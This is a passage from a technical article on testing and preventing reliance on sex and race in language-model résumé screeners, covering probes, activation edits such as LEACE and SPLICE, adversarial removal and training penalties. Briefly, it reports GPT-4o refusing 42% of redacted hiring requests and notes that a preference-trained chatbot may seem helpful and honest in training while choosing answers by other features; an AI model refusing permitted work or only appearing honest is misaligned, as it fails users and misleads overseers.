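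Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, also argue for testing activations as well as outputs. They found a direction for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from beginners. When users stated their race or gender, three models' activations shifted along this direction, while the reading level of the answers hardly changed. Stating a high or low income affected both the activations and the reading level. In a separate test on 111 résumés for an IT job, pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered the rate to 24.8%.

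These results show that demographics can affect the expertise direction and that the expertise direction can affect hiring, but not how much demographics affect hiring, because the shift that race or gender causes may be much smaller than the push. Researchers could measure that effect by pushing the activations as far as a change of race or gender shifts them.

### Accurate representations that have little effect

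A model can encode demographics even when they don't influence its output. *Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026) is about this distinction. Robbani tested whether the properties a model represents more accurately also influence its output more, as auditors might expect.

Robbani divided the survey groups into six types, each combining two attributes, such as age and political party. For each type, Robbani measured accuracy by testing whether groups with similar activations also gave similar answers in real surveys. The correlation reached 0.63 after a correction for choosing the best of more than a thousand locations.

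To test whether the model used its representation of a group's identity, Robbani swapped the outputs of all 32 attention heads, layer by layer, at the token that stated that identity. Only one type of identity, race combined with political ideology, had an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was among the types the model represented least accurately.

One attention head in layer 11 represented all six types with some accuracy. A probe on this head alone predicted the survey answers 21–31% more accurately than the model did. But when Robbani swapped only this head for groups defined by race and religion, the model's predictions moved in the wrong direction. An auditor who tested only the places where probes work best could therefore miss the places that affect the output. The swaps covered only one model, and only one layer at a time, so the model may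 also use some of these properties through several layers at once.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports the same mismatch in image models trained to count objects. Swapping the objects' activations in the middle layers strongly affected the count, although probes could barely read it there. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but swaps had no effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that steering the activations often made language models give the right answer even when the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one, could not find that answer at any middle layer. When a probe can't find a property, an auditor should still intervene on the activations before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

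### A subspace with the wrong label

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports a subspace that controls the output but doesn't represent what it is labeled as representing. The researchers studied three language models that checked whether arithmetic was correct. Using distributed alignment search, they found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the arithmetic was correct, and changing it could turn the models' wrong answers into right ones.

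The researchers then trained two probes on the subspace and tested them on new examples. A probe for whether the arithmetic was correct did no better than chance, while a probe for the model's answer was right every time. The subspace represented the answer the model was about to give, which explains why changing the subspace changed the answer.

A résumé audit could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a screener has rejected most of the women in the researchers' sample because they have less experience. Activations in a subspace that represents "about to reject" would then differ between women and men, and swapping them would flip decisions. The researchers might report that the screener relies on sex when it has used only experience. To avoid this, they should check whether the subspace still distinguishes women from men among applicants who received the same decision.

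The arithmetic study also found that when the models reasoned step by step before answering, they became more accurate by bypassing the subspace. An employer that tests a screener with step-by-step reasoning turned off should therefore repeat the test if it later turns reasoning on.

### A position where intervention does nothing

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found the opposite problem, in which a test at a single token misses information that the model uses. They gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts with five worked examples of a simple task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", followed by a new input. A probe at the last token of the examples always identified which of eight tasks the prompt contained. But when they replaced that token's activation with the average from another task, the model never switched tasks, at any of the 28 layers. Setting the activation to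 zero at a middle layer didn't reduce the model's accuracy either.

Cheng and Zhang replaced the activations for all the example answers at once. With one pair of tasks, capitalising a word and repeating it, this made the model switch tasks in 94% of 50 tests at layer 8. The earlier intervention had changed only one example, so the model could still use the others. An auditor who ran only that intervention might have concluded that the model ignored the information in the activations.

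Even the wider intervention succeeded in only 16.7% of cases on average across all 56 combinations of tasks. Cheng and Zhang attribute this low success rate to differences in the format of the answers. Changing more positions therefore reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of missing an effect.

Margaret's résumé likewise contains her first name, her college and perhaps a women's hockey club. If the researchers change the activations only at her name, the screener can still use the other cues, and her score may stay the same. The employer's test therefore changes the activations at every token of the résumé.

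### Different uses for the same inference

A model may use a property for one purpose and ignore it for another. In an informal experiment with commercial models, a tester wrote conversations for two users without stating their class. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same salary question, and the tester then asked the model to guess their incomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed about $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and $85,000 for the second, but its salary advice was almost the same, at $147,500 and $145,000. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern.

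For book requests, however, a user who wrote in a style associated with women, with a smiling emoji and exclamation marks, was more likely to get romance novels, while one who asked bluntly was more likely to get thrillers and science fiction. Across the tester's experiments, a user's apparent identity affected ideas for books, gifts and holidays more than salary, medical or investment advice. The tester suspects that the models learned in training to ignore identity where using it would look like discrimination, but to use it where that would look like personalisation.

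The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the model guessed the users' incomes only when the tester asked, so it may not have made the inference while giving the salary advice. Second, writing style conveys more than gender. In the probe experiments in *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you*, adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, but it changed the predicted class in 25% of pairs and the predicted mood in 50%. The emoji may therefore have led to romance novels because the user seemed cheerful.

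In some models, inferences about users affect serious advice. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that models represented users' demographics even when users only hinted at them, for example by writing "as a mother". It also reports that demographics inferred from indirect cues affected career recommendations in open-weight models.

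The employer should therefore test each barred inference separately. If the screener passes the test for the score and the employer later asks it for interview questions, it might suggest more questions about teamwork for Margaret and more about leadership for Martin, even though their scores still match.

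## Enforcing the constraint while the model runs

If the tests show that the score relies on sex, the employer can try to stop this without retraining the model by adding an instruction to the prompt, removing the cues from the résumé, or editing the activations while the model processes it. Instructions and redaction require few resources and no access to the model's internals, so the employer can also use them with commercial models that run on the developer's servers.

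### Instructions to ignore the property

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an instruction could remove gender bias from résumé scores. Five language models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format from 1 to 10 for jobs such as doctor, nurse and finance manager. Each résumé appeared under twelve male and twelve female names, and the versions with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. With this instruction, the gap was 0.14 points and was statistically significant in all five models. The decrease was small enough to be chance.

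They tried only one wording, whereas Karvonen and Marks tried four, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple hiring prompts, the average gap with these instructions was close to zero. When the prompt also described a real company, the gap came back. For example, with the same instructions, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates.

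The effect of an instruction was also hard to predict. Three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no immediately. The gap disappeared when they reasoned first, but returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in the company description caused the gap, but it persisted without them. As in their test of Claude 4 Sonnet, they found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning.

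Telling a small model not to discriminate can make its decisions vary more by race. Nguyen and Tan gave each application names typical of four racial groups and measured how much the decisions varied across groups, on a scale from 0 to 50. Gemma 2B scored 13.5 on university admissions. This rose to 19.6 when the prompt told it not to discriminate, and to 23.1 when the prompt added that discrimination is illegal and unethical. A prompt that repeated the word "very" four times to stress the importance of fairness lowered the score to 0.1, but only because Gemma then rejected almost everyone. The same prompt made Llama 3.2 3B accept every applicant. Both results would pass a test that measures only gaps between groups, so the employer's form also lists what must still work.

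### Redaction

Removing the names worked much better in the Japanese study. Software replaced each name with a placeholder, which reduced the 0.139-point advantage for women by 0.135 points. These figures exclude GPT-4o, which refused 42% of the requests containing the placeholder.

However, the study's result was almost guaranteed. The male and female versions of a résumé differed only in the name, so after redaction the models received identical prompts and any remaining gap was noise. Although Hoffstedde and colleagues had chosen the setting that makes answers most repeatable, identical prompts received the same score only 83% of the time, which is more noise than one might expect. An employer that limits how far any one applicant's score may move should first score some résumés several times to measure how much the scores vary on their own.

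Removing the names from real résumés leaves other cues in place, such as Margaret's women's college. Redaction also removes the name and title that the letter needs, but the employer can score the redacted résumé and write the letter from the original. Since redaction takes so little effort, it makes sense to use it even when the employer also edits the activations.

### How the edits work

The simplest edit is projection, which removes the part of an activation that lies along the concept direction. Suppose Margaret's activation at some layer is (4, 7) and that of a man with the same qualifications is (1, 3). Neither number stands for sex alone. The difference between them is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the concept direction scaled to length 1 is v = (0.6, 0.8). The calculation for Margaret is:

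1. Find how far her activation extends along v: 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8.
2. Multiply v by this amount: 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4).
3. Subtract the result: (4, 7) − (4.8, 6.4) = (−0.8, 0.6).

The man's activation extends 3 units along v, and subtracting (1.8, 2.4) from it also gives (−0.8, 0.6). The two activations are now identical, so any readout gives the same result for both. But if the score is 10 times the second number, Margaret's falls from 70 to 6 and the man's from 30 to 6. The edit moves both activations far from anything a résumé would normally produce. In preliminary tests by Karvonen and Marks, removing the race and gender directions in this way left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

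Affine concept editing avoids this by moving every activation to the midpoint between the groups. The midpoint of 8 and 3 is 5.5, so the edit adds 5.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.3, 4.4) back to (−0.8, 0.6). Both activations become (2.5, 5), halfway between the originals, so both applicants score 50.

Either edit can also remove permitted information. Suppose each extra year of experience adds (0, 1) to the activation, which is worth 10 points. The edit removes the part of that change that lies along v, leaving (−0.48, 0.36), so an extra year is now worth only 3.6 points.

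LEACE reduces this damage. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, set out the procedure:

1. Subtract the average activation, then whiten the result, which means rescaling it so that all directions vary equally and none are correlated.
2. Find the direction in which the whitened activations vary with the protected property, and project it out.
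3. Reverse the whitening and add the average back.

LEACE changes the activations less than any other linear edit that gives every group the same average activation and so defeats all linear probes. For a property with two values, it in effect estimates the property with the best linear detector and then subtracts along the difference of means. In the example, the first number depends only on sex, so the detector ignores the second number as long as sex and experience are unrelated in the sample. LEACE subtracts (1.5, 2) from Margaret's activation, which gives (2.5, 5). It subtracts the same amount for a woman with one more year of experience, so (4, 8) becomes (2.5, 6), and the extra year is still worth 10 points.

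The other two edits change more than one direction. Averaging over a subspace replaces an activation h with h − Ph + Ph̄, where P is the projection onto the subspace and h̄ is the average activation over a batch of applicants. All the applicants' activations then have the same component within the subspace and are unchanged outside it. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can set chosen features to zero. If a feature has strength 5 and its decoder direction is v, this subtracts 5v from the activation. If the feature isn't active, the activation doesn't change.

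### The strongest results

Karvonen and Marks applied affine concept editing to four open-weight models. They found one direction for race and one for gender at each layer, using short invented decision scenarios instead of résumés. Before scaling each direction to length 1, they divided every entry of the difference of means by how much that entry normally varies, which reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models. They then edited each activation z at every token and in every layer:

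z′ = z − Σ (z·u − b)u

The sum is over the two directions. For each direction u, b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Editing every layer makes sense because later layers can rebuild a property that an earlier edit removed.

With realistic prompts, the gaps in interview rates had reached 11 points in these models. The edit reduced them to typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the only cue was membership in a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the directions using other cues. This is good evidence that the directions represent more than particular names.

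The edit slightly reduced the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

The résumés all came from information technology, the prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study compared only Black with White candidates and male with female candidates. The edit also doesn't make the groups' average activations equal, because dividing by the normal variation changes the direction. A linear probe may still detect sex afterwards, which is acceptable under a non-reliance rule but not under an absence rule.

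### Weaker results in admissions and lending

Nguyen and Tan averaged over the race subspaces they had found with distributed alignment search. In Gemma 2B, this reduced their measure of bias by 57% for admissions, from 13.5 to 5.8, and by about 38% for hiring, from 8.6 to 5.3. In Llama 3.2 3B, it reduced bias by 32% for admissions but didn't help with hiring.

Projecting out the same subspace had less predictable effects. It reduced Gemma's bias in admissions by 81%. In hiring, however, it made the model reject everyone, and so did projecting out a random subspace of the same size. These subspaces took up a quarter of the activation, so it isn't surprising that setting them to zero could disable the model.

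In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested five open-weight models from 2024 on mortgage lending. In their simplest experiment, the prompt described a Black or white man asking for a loan and gave his credit score. At low scores, Mistral 7B offered Black men higher interest rates but was also more confident that their loans should be approved. The researchers countered such differences with a control vector, a direction added to the model's activations to steer it away from bias. This reduced racial gaps by 33% on average and by up to 70%.

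A control vector will probably narrow the gap between two groups' scores less than projection would. If a lender adds the same vector to every applicant's activation, a linear readout shifts every score by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. The vector can narrow it only through nonlinear parts of the model. Affine editing moves the two groups' activations by different amounts, towards each other.

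The figures from these three studies are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, tasks and measures of bias. Nguyen and Tan edited one token at one layer of small models, while Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer of larger ones. Editing a race or sex direction may remove most of a gap or only a third of it, so an employer has to measure the effect on its own model and prompt.

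### Keeping permitted inferences intact

Like erasure, an edit that applies to everything the model does can remove the information it needs to choose between "Ms" and "Mr" in the letter. MMLU scores would not reveal this loss, because the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can infer a person's sex from a name.

When the score and the letter are separate tasks, the employer can run the model twice, with the edit on for the score and off for the letter. The second run has to process the résumé again, because models usually store their computations for earlier tokens, and those stored during the first run would include the edit. Separating the two tasks is harder when a recruiter asks for an assessment and a draft letter together in a conversation. The edit would then have to stop the model from using sex to judge applicants while leaving it able to recognise sex.

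Shan and Mueller tested whether this is possible in Gemma-2-9B, using five tasks. In two, the model matched names with a race or a gender, which counts as legitimate recognition. In two others, it matched 41 professions with a race or a gender, which can only reflect stereotypes. In the fifth, it matched professions with levels of education, a connection that is partly real. When it wrote the label after the name, the unedited model identified the gender of 87.3% of names and the race of 94.9%.

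They used two main methods to choose which sparse autoencoder features to switch off. Attribution estimates how much each feature changes the probability of the model's answer. Correlation measures how consistently a feature is active when a given group appears. They set the top 100 features in each layer to zero and repeated the tasks. For race and gender, they measured stereotyping by how far the answers for professions were from an even split between groups. For education, they compared the answers with US employment statistics.

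| Features switched off | Change in bias about professions | Change in name recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender of names, by attribution | Gender: −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race of names, by attribution | Race: −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race of professions, by correlation | Race: little change | −14.5% |
| Education, by attribution | Education: +75.5%; gender: −9.7%; race: −9.4% | Not the comparison here |
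| Education, by correlation | Education: −31%; gender: −4%; race: +3% | Not the comparison here |

The race result is the most encouraging, because stereotyping fell by a third while name recognition hardly changed. But the outcome depended heavily on how Shan and Mueller chose the features. When they switched off only the features that both attribution and correlation had selected, racial stereotyping could rise by more than 95%.

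The effect also varied by job, which the average does not show. Switching off the race features moved the answers for engineers, developers and sheriffs closer to an even split, but moved those for janitors and carpenters further from it. For gender, the answers stayed the same for nearly every profession, and the improvement came from a few, such as cook, chief executive and supervisor.

In the education task, switching off the attribution features made the model answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost any job. For teachers, it had given a range of answers before and now gave only that one. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model had lost the features it relied on and gave the most common answer in its training data instead. Switching off the correlation features spread the answers for teachers more evenly and moved those for lawyers towards doctorates. An employer can't assume that a method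 that works for sex will work for another property, especially one that is partly relevant to the task.

The attribution features responded mostly to formal language and technical terms, not to race or gender. Shan and Mueller think this is why removing the features reduced stereotypes but left name recognition intact. Removing them could also make a model worse at screening résumés, where technical terms are often what the employer wants it to assess. Shan and Mueller would not have detected this problem because they didn't ask the model to judge qualifications.

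### Preserving what the task needs

LEACE changes the activations as little as possible overall, but it takes no account of which information the task needs. In data where most engineers are men, removing what distinguishes women from men also removes some of what distinguishes engineers from other people. Holstege and colleagues developed SPLICE to protect the second kind of information. It requires someone to choose a target label, such as an applicant's profession, and looks for a linear edit P that meets two conditions:

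PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Here x is the activation, z the protected property and y the target label. Σ_xz is the covariance between the activation and the property, which measures how strongly each number in the activation rises or falls with the property. Σ_xy is the same for the label. The first condition stops linear probes from recovering the property, and the second keeps the activation's covariance with the label unchanged. Of the edits that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least. No such edit exists if the two covariances point in the same direction.

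The second condition doesn't always affect the predictions. Holstege and colleagues proved that LEACE and SPLICE lead to the same predictions if someone retrains a linear readout after the edit without penalising large weights. The predictions can differ when the readout is left unchanged, as is usual with a language model.

The researchers tested this on Llama models with sentences such as "the plumber wanted that", which the model might continue with "he" or "she". Each profession had a score for stereotypical gender ("plumber" is male by stereotype) and a score for factual gender ("waitress" is female by definition). The table shows the factor by which each one-point rise in a score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect.

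| Model | Stereotype: original, LEACE, SPLICE | Fact: original, LEACE, SPLICE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 0.85, 0.79 | 15.71, 12.14, 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 0.88, 0.81 | 20.20, 16.32, 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 0.88, 0.82 | 19.02, 7.68, 13.43 |

Both edits removed the stereotype and slightly overcorrected it. LEACE also weakened the effect of factual gender in all three models. SPLICE preserved more of that effect, but made it considerably stronger in the two Llama 2 models. Preserving a covariance in the activations therefore doesn't preserve the model's behaviour. These edits were at the last layer, and Holstege and colleagues say that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

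SPLICE also raises a moral question, because the target label may itself be the product of discrimination. Suppose the activation again has one number for sex and one for experience, both measured from the average. Sex is 1 for women and −1 for men, and experience varies by about a year and is unrelated to sex. The target label is managers' past ratings, which equal

experience − 0.5 × sex

so managers marked women down by a full point compared with men. The activation's covariance with the ratings is (−0.5, 1). LEACE would set everyone's sex number to 0 and leave experience alone. SPLICE also has to preserve (−0.5, 1), and the only way to do so is to replace the sex number with −0.5 × experience.

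Screener B computes 10 × experience − 5 × sex, so after this edit it gives 12.5 points per year of experience instead of 10. Women and men with equal experience now get equal scores. But applicants of both sexes with little experience lose more than before, only because managers once marked down women.

Choosing the target label is therefore the same kind of decision as listing the permitted facts. Past ratings and hiring decisions are poor labels if anyone suspects they were biased. The result of a work-sample test is better, though people who want to correct for unequal opportunities could object to that too. Even in the Llama experiment, someone had to decide which associations between gender and professions were factual.

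### Erasing what nonlinear probes can find

LEACE and SPLICE only guard against linear probes. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much information about a concept remains after erasure, using activations from 13 language models and three concepts: gender, the safety of a reply, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). After LEACE, a small neural network could still identify the concept with accuracy about 18 percentage points higher, on average, than always guessing the most common answer. Most of this gap came from gender and safety, because linear methods already worked well on sycophancy.

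Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, trains a new network to re-encode the activations. The training minimises a measure of statistical dependence between the new activations and the protected property. This measure is zero only if the two are independent. The training also rewards dependence of the new activations on the original ones and, if labels exist, on the target task. After each round of training, a second step makes the information needed for the task easier to find without making the property easier to find, and the process repeats.

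In experiments on text, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of the best nonlinear probe to chance, while the best of the older methods had left it 8 to 14 points above chance. Obliviator preserved more task information when it had task labels to train on. The loss also varied by model, and with activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, identifying people's professions became only slightly less accurate. Obliviator removed more task information when the sample was skewed, for example when 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. An employer with few female applicants for engineering jobs would have the same problem.

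*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes a simpler edit called LEOPARD. It learns an orthogonal projection, which deletes some directions and leaves the others unchanged, so that the groups' activations have the same distribution afterwards. The user chooses how many directions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the protected property but also more of everything else. Because the training doesn't force the groups' averages to match exactly, one version applies a form of LEACE first.

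In the earlier example, where two numbers are equal in group A and opposite in group B, LEOPARD could hide the group by deleting either number, but this would also delete whatever else that number represented.

MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, makes many small changes to each activation:

1. Train a nonlinear probe to detect the property.
2. Find the direction that changes the probe's prediction for this activation fastest.
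3. Compare the activation with its nearest neighbours among unedited ones, and keep only the part of that direction along which the neighbours vary.
4. Move a short distance, limited to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
5. Repeat, training a new probe every eight rounds to find what the last one missed.

The comparison with neighbours keeps the edited activations close to ones that real inputs produce. This comparison seems to matter, since a version without it left about 6 to 10 points of recoverable information. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the main differences in how the groups' activations vary.

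Avitan and colleagues compared methods under a fixed limit on damage. For gender, for example, they measured damage as the drop in a probe's accuracy at identifying a person's profession. When accuracy could fall by at most 3 points, MANCE++ left no recoverable information on average, and Obliviator left 4 points. For gender alone, with a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ brought probes down to chance in 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator in none. However, unlike the comparison with LEACE, the comparison with Obliviator is inconsistent, because the paper reports in one place that Obliviator stayed within the limits in 13 of 39 settings and in another that it did so in all 39.

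| Method | What it guarantees | Probes that researchers tested | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEACE | No linear probe does better than a constant guess on the data used to fit it | Linear and nonlinear | Nonlinear probes can still succeed. Takes seconds. |
| Obliviator | Independence, if its measure of dependence reaches zero | Several nonlinear classifiers | Loses task information, especially without task labels |
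| LEOPARD | Identical distributions, if its measure of the difference reaches zero | Nonlinear classifiers | Deletes whole directions |
| MANCE | Nothing beyond the probes tested | A new two-layer neural network | About eight minutes on one fast chip in the gender test |

The guarantees for Obliviator and LEOPARD are weaker in practice than they look, because both methods estimate dependence from a limited sample and training may stop before that estimate reaches zero. An employer would still have to test the result with new probes, as it would with MANCE.

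Obliviator can also be impractical to use inside a language model because its output may have a different number of entries from the original activation, as Avitan and colleagues point out. When it does, the next layer can't take it as input. LEOPARD and MANCE keep the original size. But all three papers evaluate their methods with classifiers trained on the edited activations, and a language model that has to continue from those activations might behave differently.

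Nonlinear erasure suits absence rules better than it suits the résumé score. The employer's rule only forbids the model from using an applicant's sex, and Karvonen and Marks's edit kept the gaps in decisions small without aiming to defeat every probe.

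## Enforcing the constraint through training

An edit to the activations has to run every time the model scores a résumé. An employer that can train its own model could instead change the weights so that the score no longer depends on sex. Training on past scores that did not depend on sex may not be enough, because even flawless examples can leave open which facts the model should use.

### When several rules fit the same data

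Suppose that every woman in the training data has four years of experience and a score of 40, and every man has six years and a score of 60. As before, the first number in an activation represents sex and the second represents experience, so the women's activation is (3, 4) and the men's is (1, 6). The table shows three rules that fit these examples perfectly, and the scores each rule gives to Margaret and to a man, both with five years of experience.

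| Rule | Women in the data | Men in the data | Margaret (3, 5) | Man (1, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 × experience | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 − 10 × sex | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 35 + 5 × experience − 5 × sex | 40 | 60 | 45 | 55 |

Training reduces the error on the examples, which is zero for all three rules. If the weights start at zero and both numbers are measured from their averages, training ends at the mixed rule in the last row, because the two numbers predict the score equally well and each gets half the weight. The screener then scores Margaret ten points below the man, even if the people who assigned the past scores looked only at experience.

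Researchers call this problem underspecification. More data of the same kind would not help, but one woman with six years of experience and a score of 60 would rule out both rules that use sex. But real scores are noisy and a network can use thousands of features, so a few counterexamples may have little influence. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes the same risk for chatbots trained on preferences between answers. A model may seem helpful and honest in training but select its answers using other features that happened to accompany those qualities.

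### Training against an adversary

One way to keep a model from learning such a rule is to hide the property from the part that makes the decision. Adversarial removal does this by training three parts together:

- An encoder turns the text into an activation.
- A classifier predicts the correct answer from the activation.
- An adversary predicts the protected property from the same activation.

The adversary learns to reduce its own error, while the encoder and the classifier learn to minimise

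task error − λ × adversary's error

The encoder learns to produce activations that lower the classifier's loss and raise the adversary's, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary implements this. It passes activations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient passed back to the encoder by −λ.

Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced the gradient reversal layer in 2015 to help models work on new kinds of data. Other researchers soon used adversaries to hide protected properties, first in tabular data and then in text. An adversary's failure to recover a property does not prove that the property is hidden, but Li, Baldwin and Cohn, who applied the method to text in 2018, reported only the adversary's accuracy.

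Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removed the protected property. They trained small networks to predict either whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The protected properties were the writer's race, gender and age, with race inferred mainly from dialect. After training each network, they trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the protected property from the network's activations. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

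| Task and protected property | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emojis, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In all four cases, the adversary trained alongside the encoder finished at around 50% accuracy, but a new classifier of the same design could still recover some of the information. In the emoji task, the new classifier correctly identified race in 59.7% of 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

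Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the new classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8% in the emoji task. With ten adversaries, or with λ at 5, the network no longer learned to predict the emojis. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words were part of the problem, because such words appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to disguise them. The tweets for which new classifiers most consistently identified the writer's race did contain rarer words.

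They also skewed the data so that race partly predicted the right answer, as sex might in an employer's records. Without an adversary, the new classifier's accuracy on race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. Adversarial training reduced it only to 60.6%.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, repeated the experiments on gender and age and weakened part of the original result. After adversarial training, new classifiers were right about 53–54% of the time on held-out tweets from the original collection. On two other collections of tweets, they were 52.6% and 50.7% accurate on gender. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, accuracy on both properties was mostly close to 50%, although it reached 55% for age on blogs.

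Even without an adversary, the classifiers did little better than chance on new collections. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned quirks of one set of tweets, which would not bias decisions about other people. They did not retest race, for which the original evidence was stronger. An employer should therefore train a new classifier after adversarial removal and test it on résumés from a different source before concluding that information about sex has leaked.

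Later methods have the same aim but arrange the parts differently. For example, *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) adds a fourth part, a "scrubber", between the encoder and the two classifiers. All these methods enforce an absence rule, so they have the same drawback as erasure when a screener also writes letters.

### Ablating the concept during fine-tuning

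Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes a concept from a model's activations only during fine-tuning. Researchers first find the directions that represent the concept, then project them out of the activations. The finished model runs without this projection, so it keeps its normal speed and can still use the concept for other tasks. The method doesn't need training examples in which relying on the concept gives the wrong answer, because a rule based on the missing concept can't reduce the error during training.

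The main limitation of ablation, which follows from an analysis of projection by Fel and colleagues, is that it is better at preventing a new reliance than at removing an old one. If the readout is linear, its weight on sex has no effect while the sex direction is projected out, so the weight receives no training signal and keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the readout doesn't learn to use sex. But if the employer starts from Screener B, whose weight on the sex number is −5, the weight will still be −5 when the projection stops. The layers before the projection can also learn to represent sex along another direction. Finally, the method applies the same rule to every example, so it can't express exceptions.

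### Keeping components apart

A modular design divides the model into parts and blocks some of them from affecting certain answers. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) described an early example in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*. Their example is a company that trains a coding assistant on all its projects, although each employee may see only some of them. An ordinary model mixes everything it learns, so it could reveal one team's code to another. Training a separate model for every possible set of permissions would require up to 2ᵐ models for m projects, or 1,024 for ten.

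Tiwari and colleagues instead train one small module, called an expert, on each project. When an employee sends a request, the system considers only the experts for projects that the employee may see. It picks the few most relevant and combines their outputs or their weights. The requirement they set is non-interference. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical in every project the employee may see but differ in any way elsewhere. For every request x and set of permissions a, the model must satisfy

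M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

where M gives the probabilities of all possible outputs. In other words, changing the forbidden data would make no difference to what the employee sees. The part that picks the experts has to meet this condition too, because a selector trained on all the projects could reveal something through its choices.

They built the design into two older language models, GPT-2 and OPT, and tested it on Reddit posts and code. Compared with models trained only on public data, it improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 38% on the posts and 44–62% on the code. When the experts ran in parallel, answers took at most 1.9% longer.

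This guarantee is stronger than anything that depends on finding the right direction, because the forbidden expert is not used in the calculation. However, it restricts the use of training data rather than concepts. An employer could train one expert on parental-leave records and exclude it from promotion decisions, but if an employee's file mentions her pregnancy, any other expert that processes the file can still use that information. Margaret's résumé likewise reveals her sex, so a modular screener would need some way to keep every other component from inferring it from her college.

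### Adding a penalty for reliance

Reliance shaping, which Fel and colleagues introduced in November 2026, lets the model represent the property but trains it not to use it. The model learns to minimise

task loss + λ × average of ν(z, v)²

Here ν is one of the measures of violation described earlier, such as the gradient or the swap, z is the activation at the chosen layer, and v is the concept direction. A typical run goes as follows:

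1. Collect examples with and without the property, and calculate the difference of means at the chosen layer.
2. Run a batch of training examples and calculate the task loss.
3. Measure how much the output depends on the concept direction for each example, then square and average the results.
4. Multiply this average by λ, add it to the task loss, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.
5. Recalculate the direction at regular intervals, because training can move the property to a different one.

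Training with a gradient measure requires computing how the output's sensitivity to v would change if the weights changed, which is a second derivative. Standard software can compute this with a second backward pass and a few extra lines of code.

The three rules in the table have weights of 0, −10 and −5 on the sex number, so their squared gradients are 0, 100 and 25. Only the rule based on experience has both zero task loss and zero penalty, so it has the lowest total for any positive λ. More generally, Fel and colleagues prove that for linear readouts on fixed activations, if at least one of the best-fitting rules ignores the property, training with the penalty selects such a rule for any value of λ and any of their measures.

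The value of λ matters when the property does help to fit the data. Suppose past managers scored applicants as Screener B does, with 10 × experience − 5 × sex. Suppose also that half the applicants are women and that sex is unrelated to experience. With squared error as the task loss and the gradient as the measure, the trained weight on sex is

−5 / (1 + λ)

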